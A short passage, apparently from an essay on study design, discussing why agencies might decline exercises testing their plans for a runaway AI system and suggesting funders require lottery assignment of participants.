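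All six Sydney agencies agreed to take part, but they were asked about their reading of health research, which is not an embarrassing subject. An agency has more reason to refuse an exercise that might show it has no plan for a runaway AI system. Offering the reading group a free exercise after the 12 months would help. Funders could also help by paying for exercises only if the organisers agree to assign participants by lottery. A laboratory that won't let outsiders in could still assign its own teams by lottery, but the public would have to trust its account of the result.
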